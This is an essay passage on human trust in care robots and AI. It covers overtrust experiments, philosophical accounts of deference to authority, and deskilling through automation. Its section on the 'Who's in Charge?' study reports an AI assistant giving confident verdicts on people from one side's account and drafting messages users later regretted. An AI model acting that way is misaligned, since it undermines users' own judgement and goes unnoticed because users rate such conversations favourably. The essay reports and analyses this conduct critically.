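Suppose a robot that hands out tablets makes one error in 1,000 doses, at random. The chance that a user who watches 100 doses sees no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the robot made one error in 10,000 doses, the chance would be 99%. So seeing 100 correct doses hardly helps the user tell which error rate the robot has. A user who first thought the two rates equally likely should then be only 52% confident that the robot has the lower one.

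At three doses a day, 100 doses take about a month. The user would have to watch about 3,000 doses, or nearly three years' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. By then, the maker will probably have changed the software. A robot that got one dose in ten wrong would be much easier to judge, because it would almost certainly make a mistake within the first month.

When users have little evidence of how well a robot does one task, they may judge it by how well it does another. Bruno's daughter has seen the robot bring the right coat every morning, so she lets it sort his tablets, although recognising a coat is much easier than reading the small print on a packet. People may partly take such differences into account. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) tested whether a robot's earlier failure damages trust less when it happened in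 an unrelated task. The results leaned that way, but the study was a pilot with only nine participants.

Fluent speech may be the most misleading evidence of a robot's competence, because a robot can explain a medicine clearly and still pick up the wrong box. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that the fluency of language models could worsen automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including what people can see for themselves. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* lists overtrust as an open challenge for robots that use these models, partly because the models sometimes make things up or reason inconsistently.

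Reliability also makes people pay less attention. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. According to Lee and See, the crew failed to intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At home, Chen may remember 1,000 tasks without a problem, but if Chen checks only one task in ten, nobody checked 900 of them.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from overtrust. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, cite research in which doctors who trusted detection software too much could overlook certain cancers. They also cite a review that found occasional wrong advice from automated systems may lead experts to reverse their own decisions.

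### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots took place at Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). On some of the bad runs, it went into the wrong room and circled twice.

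While each participant sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in by, and all 26 of them followed it.

The researchers then tried more obvious failures with a few more people. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the safe way they had come. Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it. This figure is a little hard to interpret, since people who stood by the robot in a smoky hallway may just not have known what to do.

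It's also unclear how much trust was involved. 81% of participants said following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect participants inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. Many hadn't noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. Some assumed the smoke was part of the experiment, and some didn't feel in immediate danger. Earlier research also suggests that people in emergencies accept most instructions, so a stranger in a high-visibility jacket might have had the same effect.

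People were much less forgiving in simulations. Wagner and colleagues describe online experiments in which participants chose whether to follow a guide robot through one maze and then, after seeing how it did, through a second. After one failure, the number who chose to follow fell by 50% when the task was to survive an emergency, and by 30% when it was to earn a bonus of up to a dollar. Some of those playing for the bonus said they no longer trusted the robot but used it again because they thought it was better than no guide. Ana could easily end up using a bad robot arm she didn't trust, for the same reason.

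The studies are hard to reconcile, though stress may explain part of the difference. If so, the smoke experiment is a better guide to how users will react to a robot's shouted warning than to how they will judge the robot over months of ordinary meals.

### Odd requests at home

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues introduced participants to a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then made some unusual requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a potted plant. People who had seen the faulty version rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its mistakes had little effect on whether they did as it asked. Their willingness to comply did depend on whether the effects of a request could be undone.

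So a user's low opinion of a robot may not protect them from its bad advice. But people in a laboratory may obey a robot because they assume the researchers want them to. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a much smaller version of the experiment by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, also found no significant difference in trust between a correct robot and a faulty one. It had too few participants to be strong evidence, but some of them hesitated before throwing away a full bottle of dish soap and looked to the researchers for confirmation, which Bruno couldn't do at home.

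Serena Booth's field study avoided this problem because the participants didn't know they were in an experiment. Her robot asked people to let it into a locked student residence. Robohub's *In automation we trust* reports that people on their own let it in 19% of the time, and groups 71%. Wagner and colleagues add that 13 of the 15 people who thought the robot might be carrying a bomb let it in anyway. Those 13 can't have let it in because they had confidence in the robot.

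### Parents and exoskeletons

When a child uses a robot, the child may be hurt because someone else trusts it too much. In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein and colleagues imagine parents who let a robot coach continue a therapy session even though their child is distressed, because they assume the robot knows better than they do when to stop.

*Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* reports a survey of 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that help the wearer walk. More than 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing one. The maker of one such device warns against using it for sports or on stairs.

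This is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds. As Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge, the question was about trust in the child rather than in the exoskeleton, and a parent might trust the child because the child is sensible. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups and had all their answers within two days instead of the weeks they had expected, and about two thirds of the parents had a postgraduate degree. The parents' predictions are more worrying, because 59 expected their child to try running in an exoskeleton and 27 expected climbing.

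### When people trust a robot too little

Undertrust gets less attention, perhaps because nobody investigates an accident that a rejected robot would have prevented. Lee and See mention paper mills that lost much of the potential benefit of automated controllers because operators refused to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

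Suppose Bruno gets one dose in 20 wrong without help, and the robot gets one in 1,000 wrong. At three doses a day, he would make about 55 mistakes a year, and the robot would make about one. Now suppose the robot makes its mistake in the first month, and his daughter sees it and sends the robot back. Bruno will again make about one mistake a week, most of which she won't see. He will be worse off unless the robot's errors are around 50 times as harmful as his.

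The error should make her less confident in the robot than if it had made no mistakes, but it is no reason to think the robot is as unreliable as Bruno. A robot that errs once in 1,000 doses has about a 9% chance of making exactly one mistake in 100. A robot as unreliable as Bruno would have only about a 3% chance, because it would typically make five.

She should still find out what caused the mistake. If the robot dropped a tablet, she can probably keep using the robot. If it confused two medicines with similar packets, it will do so again whenever it sees those packets, and she can learn little about that risk from the average error rate.

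### Stated confidence, explanations and shown limits

These remedies should bring trust closer to what the robot can do, which sometimes means raising trust. For example, a robot could state how confident it is. This helps only if its confidence is calibrated, so that it's wrong about one time in 100 when it reports 99% confidence. A user who sees few errors can't check that calibration either.

Another way to convey uncertainty is to show that the software might have answered differently. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people inspected a language model's responses in three forms: a single response, ten responses, and ten responses with help making sense of them. It found no statistically significant differences in trust or in how human the model seemed. It would also be a lot to ask Bruno to read ten answers before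 he takes a tablet.

Explanations have done somewhat better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared plans from a language model with plans from conventional planning software. People's trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. The model's explanations made people better at judging the plans but had little effect on how much they trusted the model. That is a good result, because explanations should help people catch bad plans. Letting the model refine its plans had a less welcome effect. It showed some potential to increase trust but didn't significantly improve people's ability to judge the plans. Both experiments tested software without a body, so they are only indirect evidence about robots.

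Showing people a robot's limits seems to work poorly if it happens too early. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, and a robot can't report a fault it hasn't detected. Even after being told that the robot had broken down, people followed it a few minutes later. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. This suggests that a warning should come when the user has to decide. If the robot can't read a label, it should tell Bruno as it hands him the box, rather than leave the warning to a manual his daughter read in the spring.

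In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein and colleagues suggest stronger measures. A robot could stop unless the user presses a button from time to time, or work only when a carer is nearby. It could also fail on purpose, since early research on automation found that occasional mistakes keep people alert. They point out that an exoskeleton that won't start climbing a ladder may prevent a fall, whereas one that fails halfway up would almost guarantee an injury. Deliberate failure also deceives users unless they have agreed to it beforehand, and it may lead them to reject a robot they would be better off keeping.

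None of these measures gives a user enough observations to estimate a very low error rate, but many households together could collect enough. If 1,000 homes each record 100 doses, a robot that errs once in 1,000 doses will make about 100 errors, which is enough for a fairly good estimate. If the maker published such figures for each task and software version, Bruno's daughter would learn far more from them than from a month of watching. But somebody in those homes would have to notice and report the errors, and she would have to trust whoever counted them.

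## Deference to a robot's judgement

Suppose the maker does publish honest figures, and Ana learns that her robot answers a certain kind of question correctly 99% of the time. Her trust can now match its reliability, but she still has to decide what to do when they disagree. She defers if she adopts the robot's answer because the robot gave it, without settling the question by her own reasoning. How far she should defer depends a great deal on what she asked.

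### Facts, actions and values

In one week, Ana asks the robot three questions. Is the mole on her back dangerous? Which breathing exercise should she do today? Would a treatment that offers her another year, much of it in hospital, be worth having?

A biopsy can show whether Ana's mole is cancerous. If software has assessed thousands of moles, and biopsies have nearly always confirmed its answers, Ana has a good reason to believe its answer about hers. But that record is limited to moles on skin like hers, photographed in decent light, so it doesn't show whether the software can assess the rash on her arm.

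Which exercise Ana should do is only partly a factual question. The robot may have an excellent record of predicting which exercise will most improve her lung capacity. But Ana exercises so that she can talk through an evening with friends, and the exercise that helps her lungs most may leave her too tired to talk. The robot's record is a reason to defer to its predictions about what each exercise will do, but not to its choice of exercise, unless someone scored its past choices against what Ana wants.

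No biopsy can show whether the extra year is worth it. A robot's maker could still try to build a record by asking patients a year later whether they were glad they had the treatment. If 80% said yes, that would be useful to know, but the patients who died couldn't answer, and Ana may be more like the other 20%. She can defer to the robot about her chances of survival and what the hospital stay involves, but she will still have to decide whether the year is worth it.

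The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws a related distinction between theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, and practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. A robot with a good record of diagnosing moles could be a theoretical authority. But its diagnosis alone can't settle whether Ana should have a mole removed, because that also depends on how much she minds scars, hospitals and worry.

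### When the robot and the user disagree

Every evening, the robot holds up two similar boxes, one of which contains tonight's tablets. Each box is equally likely to be the right one. Ana picks correctly 90% of the time and the robot 99%, and their mistakes are independent, so a box that fools one of them is no more likely than any other to fool the other. On average, 1,000 evenings would divide like this:

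| | Ana right | Ana wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 891 | 99 |
| Robot wrong | 9 | 1 |

Ana and the robot disagree on 108 of 1,000 evenings, and the robot is right on 99 of those, or about 92%. If Ana has no other information, she should usually defer to the robot.

However, Ana disagrees with the robot on nine of the ten evenings when it is mistaken. She is usually wrong when she disagrees, but if she yields silently, or stops forming an opinion because the robot is nearly always right, nobody will notice its mistakes.

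So Ana should speak up when she disagrees with the robot, even though she will probably be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist who judges photographs correctly 95% of the time decides on the 108 evenings when they disagree. The pharmacist will get about 5.4 of these wrong. Ana and the robot also make the same mistake on one evening, which brings the total to 6.4 errors instead of ten and lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.64%.

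The pharmacist is less accurate than the robot but still reduces errors, because the robot is right only 92% of the time on the evenings when someone calls the pharmacist. A third judge who is right less than about 92% of the time would increase errors. If Ana instead asked a friend who is only as accurate as she is, the error rate would rise to 1.18%. Even with the pharmacist, it takes 30 calls to prevent one mistake, which is probably worth it for heart medicine but not for vitamins.

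All of this assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that some boxes mislead both Ana and the robot, so that Ana is also wrong on five of the robot's ten bad evenings, though each makes as many mistakes overall as before. They now disagree on 100 evenings. The pharmacist gets five of those wrong, and on another five evenings nobody calls because Ana and the robot agree on the wrong box. That makes ten errors, the same as always following the robot. If Ana shares eight of the robot's errors, calling the pharmacist when they disagree gives 12.7 errors, which is worse than never calling and following the robot. The result is worse still if the photograph misleads the pharmacist too.

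Ana will share many of the robot's errors if she learned from the robot which box is which, or if she hears its answer before giving her own. A simple precaution is for the robot to ask her first.

The advice to yield also depended on both answers being equally likely at the start, but most moles are harmless. Suppose one in 100 is dangerous, and Ana and the robot are as accurate as before on both dangerous and harmless moles. If the robot calls a mole dangerous and Ana thinks it is harmless, the chance that it is dangerous is only 10%, despite the robot's 99% accuracy. As with the needless grabs on the stairs, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings when the danger is rare. Ana would be right to believe that the mole is probably harmless, but she should still act on the robot's warning and show it to a doctor, since a 10% chance of cancer is easily worth an appointment.

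### Raz's test for authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that better judgement could give one person authority over another's actions. According to his "normal justification thesis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would "better comply with reasons which apply to him" by following the first's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz also held that directives should be based on reasons the person already has, and that they replace those reasons rather than add to them.

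Left to herself, Ana does too many breathing exercises on good days and spends the next day exhausted. If following the robot's plan brings her closer to what she wants from the exercises, on Raz's account the robot's instruction to rest today can bind her. She shouldn't weigh it against how fresh she feels, because the plan already takes that into account. If she reopened the question every morning, she would again be relying on the judgement that the plan was meant to replace.

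A directive replaces only some of a person's reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of a manager whose instructions override an employee's view about what is most efficient, but perhaps not the employee's objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the robot's plan may override Ana's feeling that she is fresh, but not a new pain in her chest.

This account seems to favour a superior robot. The better the robot gets, the more often Ana would do better by following it, and a robot that was best at everything would appear to have authority over everything.

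Raz's account of authority has a second requirement, the independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Which tablet Ana should take tonight is such a matter. The condition leaves her to decide whether to have the treatment and whom to invite on Friday, even if the robot could predict which guests she would enjoy most. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many people found his account implausible and that it may look too thin.

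Whether the exception applies to a decision seems to depend on the person. Chen finds planning dinner a chore and is happy to let a robot that does it better take over. Ana depends on others for nearly everything, so choosing dinner may be one of the few decisions she makes each day. The same robot, with the same record, could therefore have authority over Chen's menu but not Ana's.

Raz's test refers to "reasons which apply to him", so anyone applying it to Ana must also say which reasons she has. If a robot's software leaves out her friends, like that of the robot that misread her coffee orders, it can seem to pass the test even when obeying the robot serves her badly.

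Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, makes the more basic objection that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that they have authority. Ana may be foolish to ignore the robot's plan, but that doesn't mean she owes it obedience or that it may reproach her for skipping a day. Raz's test is more convincing as advice to Ana about when to follow the robot than as a justification for the robot to insist.

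### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces the person's other reasons for or against that belief. This applies only if the person conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead to the truth than the person's own reasoning. Zagzebski sees no conflict with autonomy, because people who govern their own beliefs well will notice that others are better placed to answer some questions. The authority needn't be a person, and she gives satellite navigation as an example.

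The main argument for replacement is about track records. Suppose Ana combines her own view with the robot's, and so overrules it on 12 of the 108 evenings when they disagree. If those 12 evenings are typical of the 108, she will be wrong on 11 of them and right on one, which doubles her total errors from 10 to 20.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a person who disagrees with an expert has a third option, suspending judgement. Zagzebski replies that the expert has the same option. If the expert says the evidence is inconclusive, the person should defer to that judgement too, and will still do better than by deciding alone when to suspend judgement. With a robot, this reply works only if the robot reports uncertainty when it should.

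On the rival view, an expert's word is one reason to weigh with the others, though it may carry a lot of weight. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) attributes this view to Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, among others. Lackey worries that people who let an authority replace their own reasons may be unable to recognise a bad authority, especially in a community that has taught them to trust it. Jäger and others object that replacing people's own reasons in this way cuts them off from the grounds of their beliefs. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis and stops thinking about the symptoms may no longer know what supports the diagnosis.

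Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and it gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people recognise when an expert is beyond their competence. He also writes that current systems don't give reasons the way people do. Many language models now explain themselves at length, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

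He proposes that users should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area where someone has validated the system
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider

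The last of these matters most for Ana. If the box just looks wrong to her, she has no new evidence, because her 90% record already includes such hunches. But suppose the pharmacist phoned while the robot was charging and told her that the packaging had changed. The robot doesn't have this information, and its 99% record probably doesn't cover new packaging. Ana should tell the robot and ask again, or trust the pharmacist over the robot.

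If Ana has to pick one of the two boxes and has no such evidence, weighing and replacing lead to the same choice, because the robot's view, weighed correctly, always outweighs hers. But if she lets the robot's view replace hers, she will be 99% confident every evening, whereas if she weighs both, she will be 99.9% confident when they agree and only 92% confident when they don't. That lower confidence gives her a reason to call the pharmacist on the evenings they disagree.

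This is a good argument for weighing, but it also reveals a gap in Lange's list. Ana isn't comparably reliable, and on an ordinary evening she has no new evidence. If she followed the list strictly, she would defer on all 108 evenings and miss the nine errors she could have caught by dissenting. She would do better to follow his general principle that the system's answer is one reason among others.

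A defender of replacement could say that the robot should weigh Ana's judgement against its own. Ana gives her answer first, the robot lowers its confidence from 99% to 92% in response, and Ana then adopts the result. This may well be more accurate than leaving the weighing to Ana, since few people can do the calculation at the bedside. But she still has to form her own opinion before she defers, and the robot has to treat that opinion as evidence rather than as something to correct.

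Few current AI systems meet Lange's standards for deference. He asks for sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when a system has gone wrong. Medical imaging software that has passed strict clinical trials comes closest. So Ana may have good reason to defer to a program that only assesses moles, but much less reason to defer to a general-purpose companion robot when it assesses them.

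### Doing right on a machine's word

A friend's 15-year-old son tells Chen that he has been skipping school and asks Chen to keep it secret. Chen asks the household robot what to do. It says Chen should tell the boy's parents, but warn the boy first. Suppose this advice is right, and Chen follows it without understanding why it is right.

The parents find out, which is good for the boy, but it also matters whether Chen understands why they should know. Suppose that when Chen warns him, the boy says he has been staying away from school because his father hits him and looks for him there first. Someone who understood why the parents should know would see that the reason no longer holds for the father. Chen knows only the instruction and may carry it out anyway. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that moral understanding includes the ability to apply reasons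 to new cases like this one and to explain why an act is right.

Chen also owes the boy an explanation. If the boy asks why Chen broke his confidence, "the robot told me to" is a poor answer, because he confided in Chen and would reasonably expect Chen to have thought about it. Breaking the confidence may be right and still show less concern for the boy than it seems to.

Zagzebski accepts part of this. She argues that taking a moral belief on authority can be justified in the same way as taking any other belief, but that moral understanding can't come from testimony, although other people can help someone reach it. Robert Paul Wolff was stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own moral assessment in every case, so she may never do something just because an authority commands it.

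Wolff's standard seems too strict for ordinary life. People who are angry with a brother or sister often know that they can't judge the quarrel fairly, and it's sensible for them to take a fair-minded friend's advice. If they insisted on understanding everything before acting well, their relatives would suffer in the meantime. When a decision is urgent, it is better to do the right thing on good advice and understand it later than to do the wrong thing independently.

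The difficulty with deferring to a robot is knowing whether its advice is good, because no test can confirm a moral judgement the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Zagzebski suggests asking instead whether the beliefs a person gets from an authority are more likely to survive that person's own conscientious reflection than the beliefs the person would have formed alone. Chen could compile a kind of moral track record for the robot by looking back over a year of its advice and asking how much of it still seems right.

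But looking back can fail in the same way as the pharmacist's check. If Chen looks back with the robot's help, or has picked up its way of describing people, the robot's errors will survive the reflection because Chen now shares them. Zagzebski's own examples of moral authorities are Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. She thinks people can recognise their wisdom across historical periods, whereas the model in a home robot may be a few months old.

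A robot can help without replacing Chen's judgement. It could ask what the boy is afraid of, or point out that a promise to a child may carry different weight when the child is at risk. If Chen then sees for themselves why the mother should know and the father perhaps shouldn't, Chen is no longer deferring to the robot.

### "Who's in Charge?": evidence from chat

People already take questions like Chen's to machines. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful deference in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

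They count a person as disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Since a conversation seldom reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for instance when a user lets the assistant make a moral judgement or a personal decision for them. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is easier to achieve on such a short scale.

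Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The two other kinds, concerning value judgements and actions, were rarer but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but less than 1% of those about software development.

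In the conversations about values, users often asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The assistant gave definite verdicts on people based only on the user's account, and users rarely objected. In other conversations, it wrote whole messages to partners and relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018%. Some people who sent a message the assistant had written regretted it immediately, and one cluster of these conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements, but people who have absorbed someone else's values may never notice, let alone mention it in the same chat.

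Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably lower bounds. That is plausible, but even a few false alarms can inflate rates this low. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about two fifths of the 0.048%.

The finding most relevant to deference is that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, in a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, often because they regretted it, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. So a maker that relied on user ratings to detect harmful deference would miss much of it. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether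 the assistant, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

None of this evidence comes from robots. The study examined each conversation with one company's assistant separately, whereas a home robot may talk to the same person for years. A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected, because a few users may account for many of the worst conversations.

Some differences suggest the average rate would be higher at home. About 40% of the conversations in the study concerned software development, where the risk was lowest, while a care robot mostly deals with health, daily life and the people around its user. Disempowerment potential was also higher among users who were vulnerable or who depended on the assistant, and Ana and Bruno depend on their robots for much more than conversation.

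A robot might do better in other respects. It can see the room, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on one person's account of a quarrel, and a visiting daughter may overhear bad advice that would have stayed private on a phone. Nobody has yet measured the net effect of these differences. The study is reasonable evidence that people seek and accept verdicts about values from a machine, but it doesn't show how often they would do so with a machine that lives with them.

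The most important difference between a robot and a chatbot is probably that the robot can act. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message ending a relationship can still reconsider before pressing "send". A robot that can send messages, turn visitors away or cancel an appointment could act on its own judgement as soon as the user agrees.

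## How people lose the ability to do and to judge what the robot does

Ana's disagreements with the robot about the tablet boxes are useful only while she is good at telling the boxes apart. When she picked correctly 90% of the time, calling the pharmacist whenever the two disagreed cut the errors from ten in 1,000 evenings to 6.4. Suppose she then lets the robot choose for two years, and her accuracy falls to 70%. She and the robot now disagree on 304 evenings instead of 108. The pharmacist gets 5% of those wrong, or about 15, and on another three evenings Ana and the robot make the same mistake. That makes 18 errors, compared with ten when the robot chooses alone, so Ana would now be safer if the robot's choice always stood.

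The robot is no better than it was two years ago, but Ana has got worse, so the capability gap between them has widened and she has more reason to defer to it.

### Three losses

A robot's help can lead to three losses. The user can lose a physical or practical ability. Bruno still dresses and lifts a kettle by himself, but he may not be able to after a robot has done both for him for a year. A carer can lose a skill, such as getting a frail man out of a chair without hurting his shoulder. Either of them can also lose the knowledge needed to tell whether the robot is doing the job well.

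Ana has already lost the use of her arms, but she could still lose her skill at giving directions. Someone who needs help with nearly everything has to be good at this, such as when telling a new nurse where to put her hands and which hip to avoid. If the robot anticipates what Ana wants for long enough, she may be out of practice when a stranger has to lift her.

People can often judge a task that they can't do. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and Chen could give up ironing and still notice a creased shirt, because these results are obvious and immediate. Judging is harder when a bad result is hidden or comes late. The same diner can't taste that the chicken sat in a warm kitchen all afternoon. If the robot stretches Bruno's stiff shoulder slightly wrongly, the damage may take months to show. A physiotherapist who has stretched hundreds of shoulders by hand could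 see the mistake at once, but Bruno's daughter probably couldn't.

People lose the ability to judge a task along with the ability to do it mainly when they can't see the result in time and have to judge how the task is done. A nurse who takes a pulse by hand learns what that patient's pulse usually feels like, and notices if his skin is clammy. If a machine takes it for her, she may have nothing to compare an odd reading with. Even a diner, who can taste the result, relies on comparison, and after five years of the robot's soup may have forgotten that soup can be better.

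### Disuse, reward and slacking

The simplest cause is disuse. Kortebein and colleagues found in 2007 that healthy older people lost almost a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs during ten days of bed rest. Having a robot fetch a glass of water reduces a person's movement much less than bed rest does, but short walks to the kitchen may be most of the exercise a frail person gets.

Helpers can also reward people for doing less. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues watched care home residents wash, dress and eat, and recorded what the staff did next. Staff usually stepped in when a resident waited for help, but mostly didn't respond when a resident managed alone. Dependence was therefore a fairly reliable way to get attention, as Baltes describes in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996). When her group trained staff to respond to independence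 instead, residents did more for themselves.

A robot could easily repeat this pattern. If its makers score it on how quickly Bruno gets dressed, it will take over the buttons as soon as he fumbles, and responding when he manages alone won't improve its score. The reward for needing help would be different, though, because a nurse's help comes with some company, whereas a robot's mostly saves effort.

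Saving effort seems to be reason enough for people to let a robot do their work. Rehabilitation robots guide a patient's arm or leg through a movement to help them relearn it, for example after a stroke. In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (2008), Wolbrecht and colleagues found that stroke patients let such a robot take over the work when it could. Engineers call this slacking, though patients may neither intend nor notice it.

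The usual remedy is assist-as-needed control, in which the robot keeps reducing its help unless the patient's errors show that more is necessary. A simple version updates the help after each repetition:

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The error is how far the patient fell short of the intended movement, and g sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The number f is the share of its current help that the robot keeps after each repetition. If f is 1, the help never fades. If f is 0.9 and the patient makes no errors, the help falls by a tenth with each repetition, to about 35% of its original level after ten.

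The patient is adjusting too, which makes the choice of f more important than it looks. Suppose a movement takes 100 units of force. From one repetition to the next, the patient keeps 95% of her effort and adds 20% of whatever force was missing. The robot adds 10% of the missing force, so g is 0.1. After many repetitions, the forces settle at these levels:

| f | Patient's force | Robot's force | Missing force |
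|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 27 | 67 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In these invented numbers, a robot that never reduces its help ends up doing everything. The same would happen with any patient who tries even slightly less when nothing goes wrong. The last row is also the only one without errors, so a maker who judged the robot by how accurately the arm moved would choose the setting that leaves the patient doing nothing.

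The robot has to leave part of the movement for the patient to do, so that she keeps working. That is fine when she practises lifting a cup in a clinic, but on the stairs the missing force could make her fall.

In *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, Wilson (2022) applies a similar idea to robots that help by talking. His software uses speech and gaze to place a person on a five-step scale, from absorbed in the task to openly seeking the robot's help. It then chooses among four levels of help: encouragement, a hint, a direct instruction or a gesture. If Bruno looks back and forth between the kettle and the robot, he probably wants confirmation, so the robot can tell him he is doing fine rather than what to do next. Wilson warns that too little help also reduces people's independence, because they can't finish the task. He presents no evidence that the design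 preserves anyone's abilities, and acknowledges that researchers still need a way to measure whether it supports autonomy.

### The carer who has to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a job usually leave a person to take over when the machine fails. That person no longer practises the job but needs more skill than before, because machines tend to fail in unusual situations.

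Suppose a robot moves a man in or out of bed six times a day and fails once in 500 transfers. If five carers share the shifts, each has to finish a transfer by hand a little less than once a year, with the robot stuck and the man halfway out of bed. If the maker cuts the failure rate to one in 5,000, each carer will do this about once in 11 years. The man is much safer on an ordinary day, but when the robot does fail, the carer will hardly remember what to do. This would happen even if she always paid attention, because watching the robot doesn't give her practice at lifting.

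Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated system can draw on skills they learned doing the job by hand, which later generations won't have. Carers who lifted people for 20 years before the robot arrived can probably tell when a lift is going wrong, but those who start out with the robot will have to learn this some other way.

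### Evidence from endoscopy

The best-known recent evidence of such a loss comes from doctors who use software rather than carers who use robots. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Spotting adenomas takes judgement, so losing that skill would be the third kind of loss.

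*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. From late 2021, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

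Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when similar software was on, as they might if the doctors were waiting for it to mark something.

But the study was observational, and other things changed over the same winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose by almost three quarters. The fall was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that might have affected the results.

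With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors might have become so reliant on the software that it couldn't fully compensate, but a change in patients or workload could explain both falls more simply.

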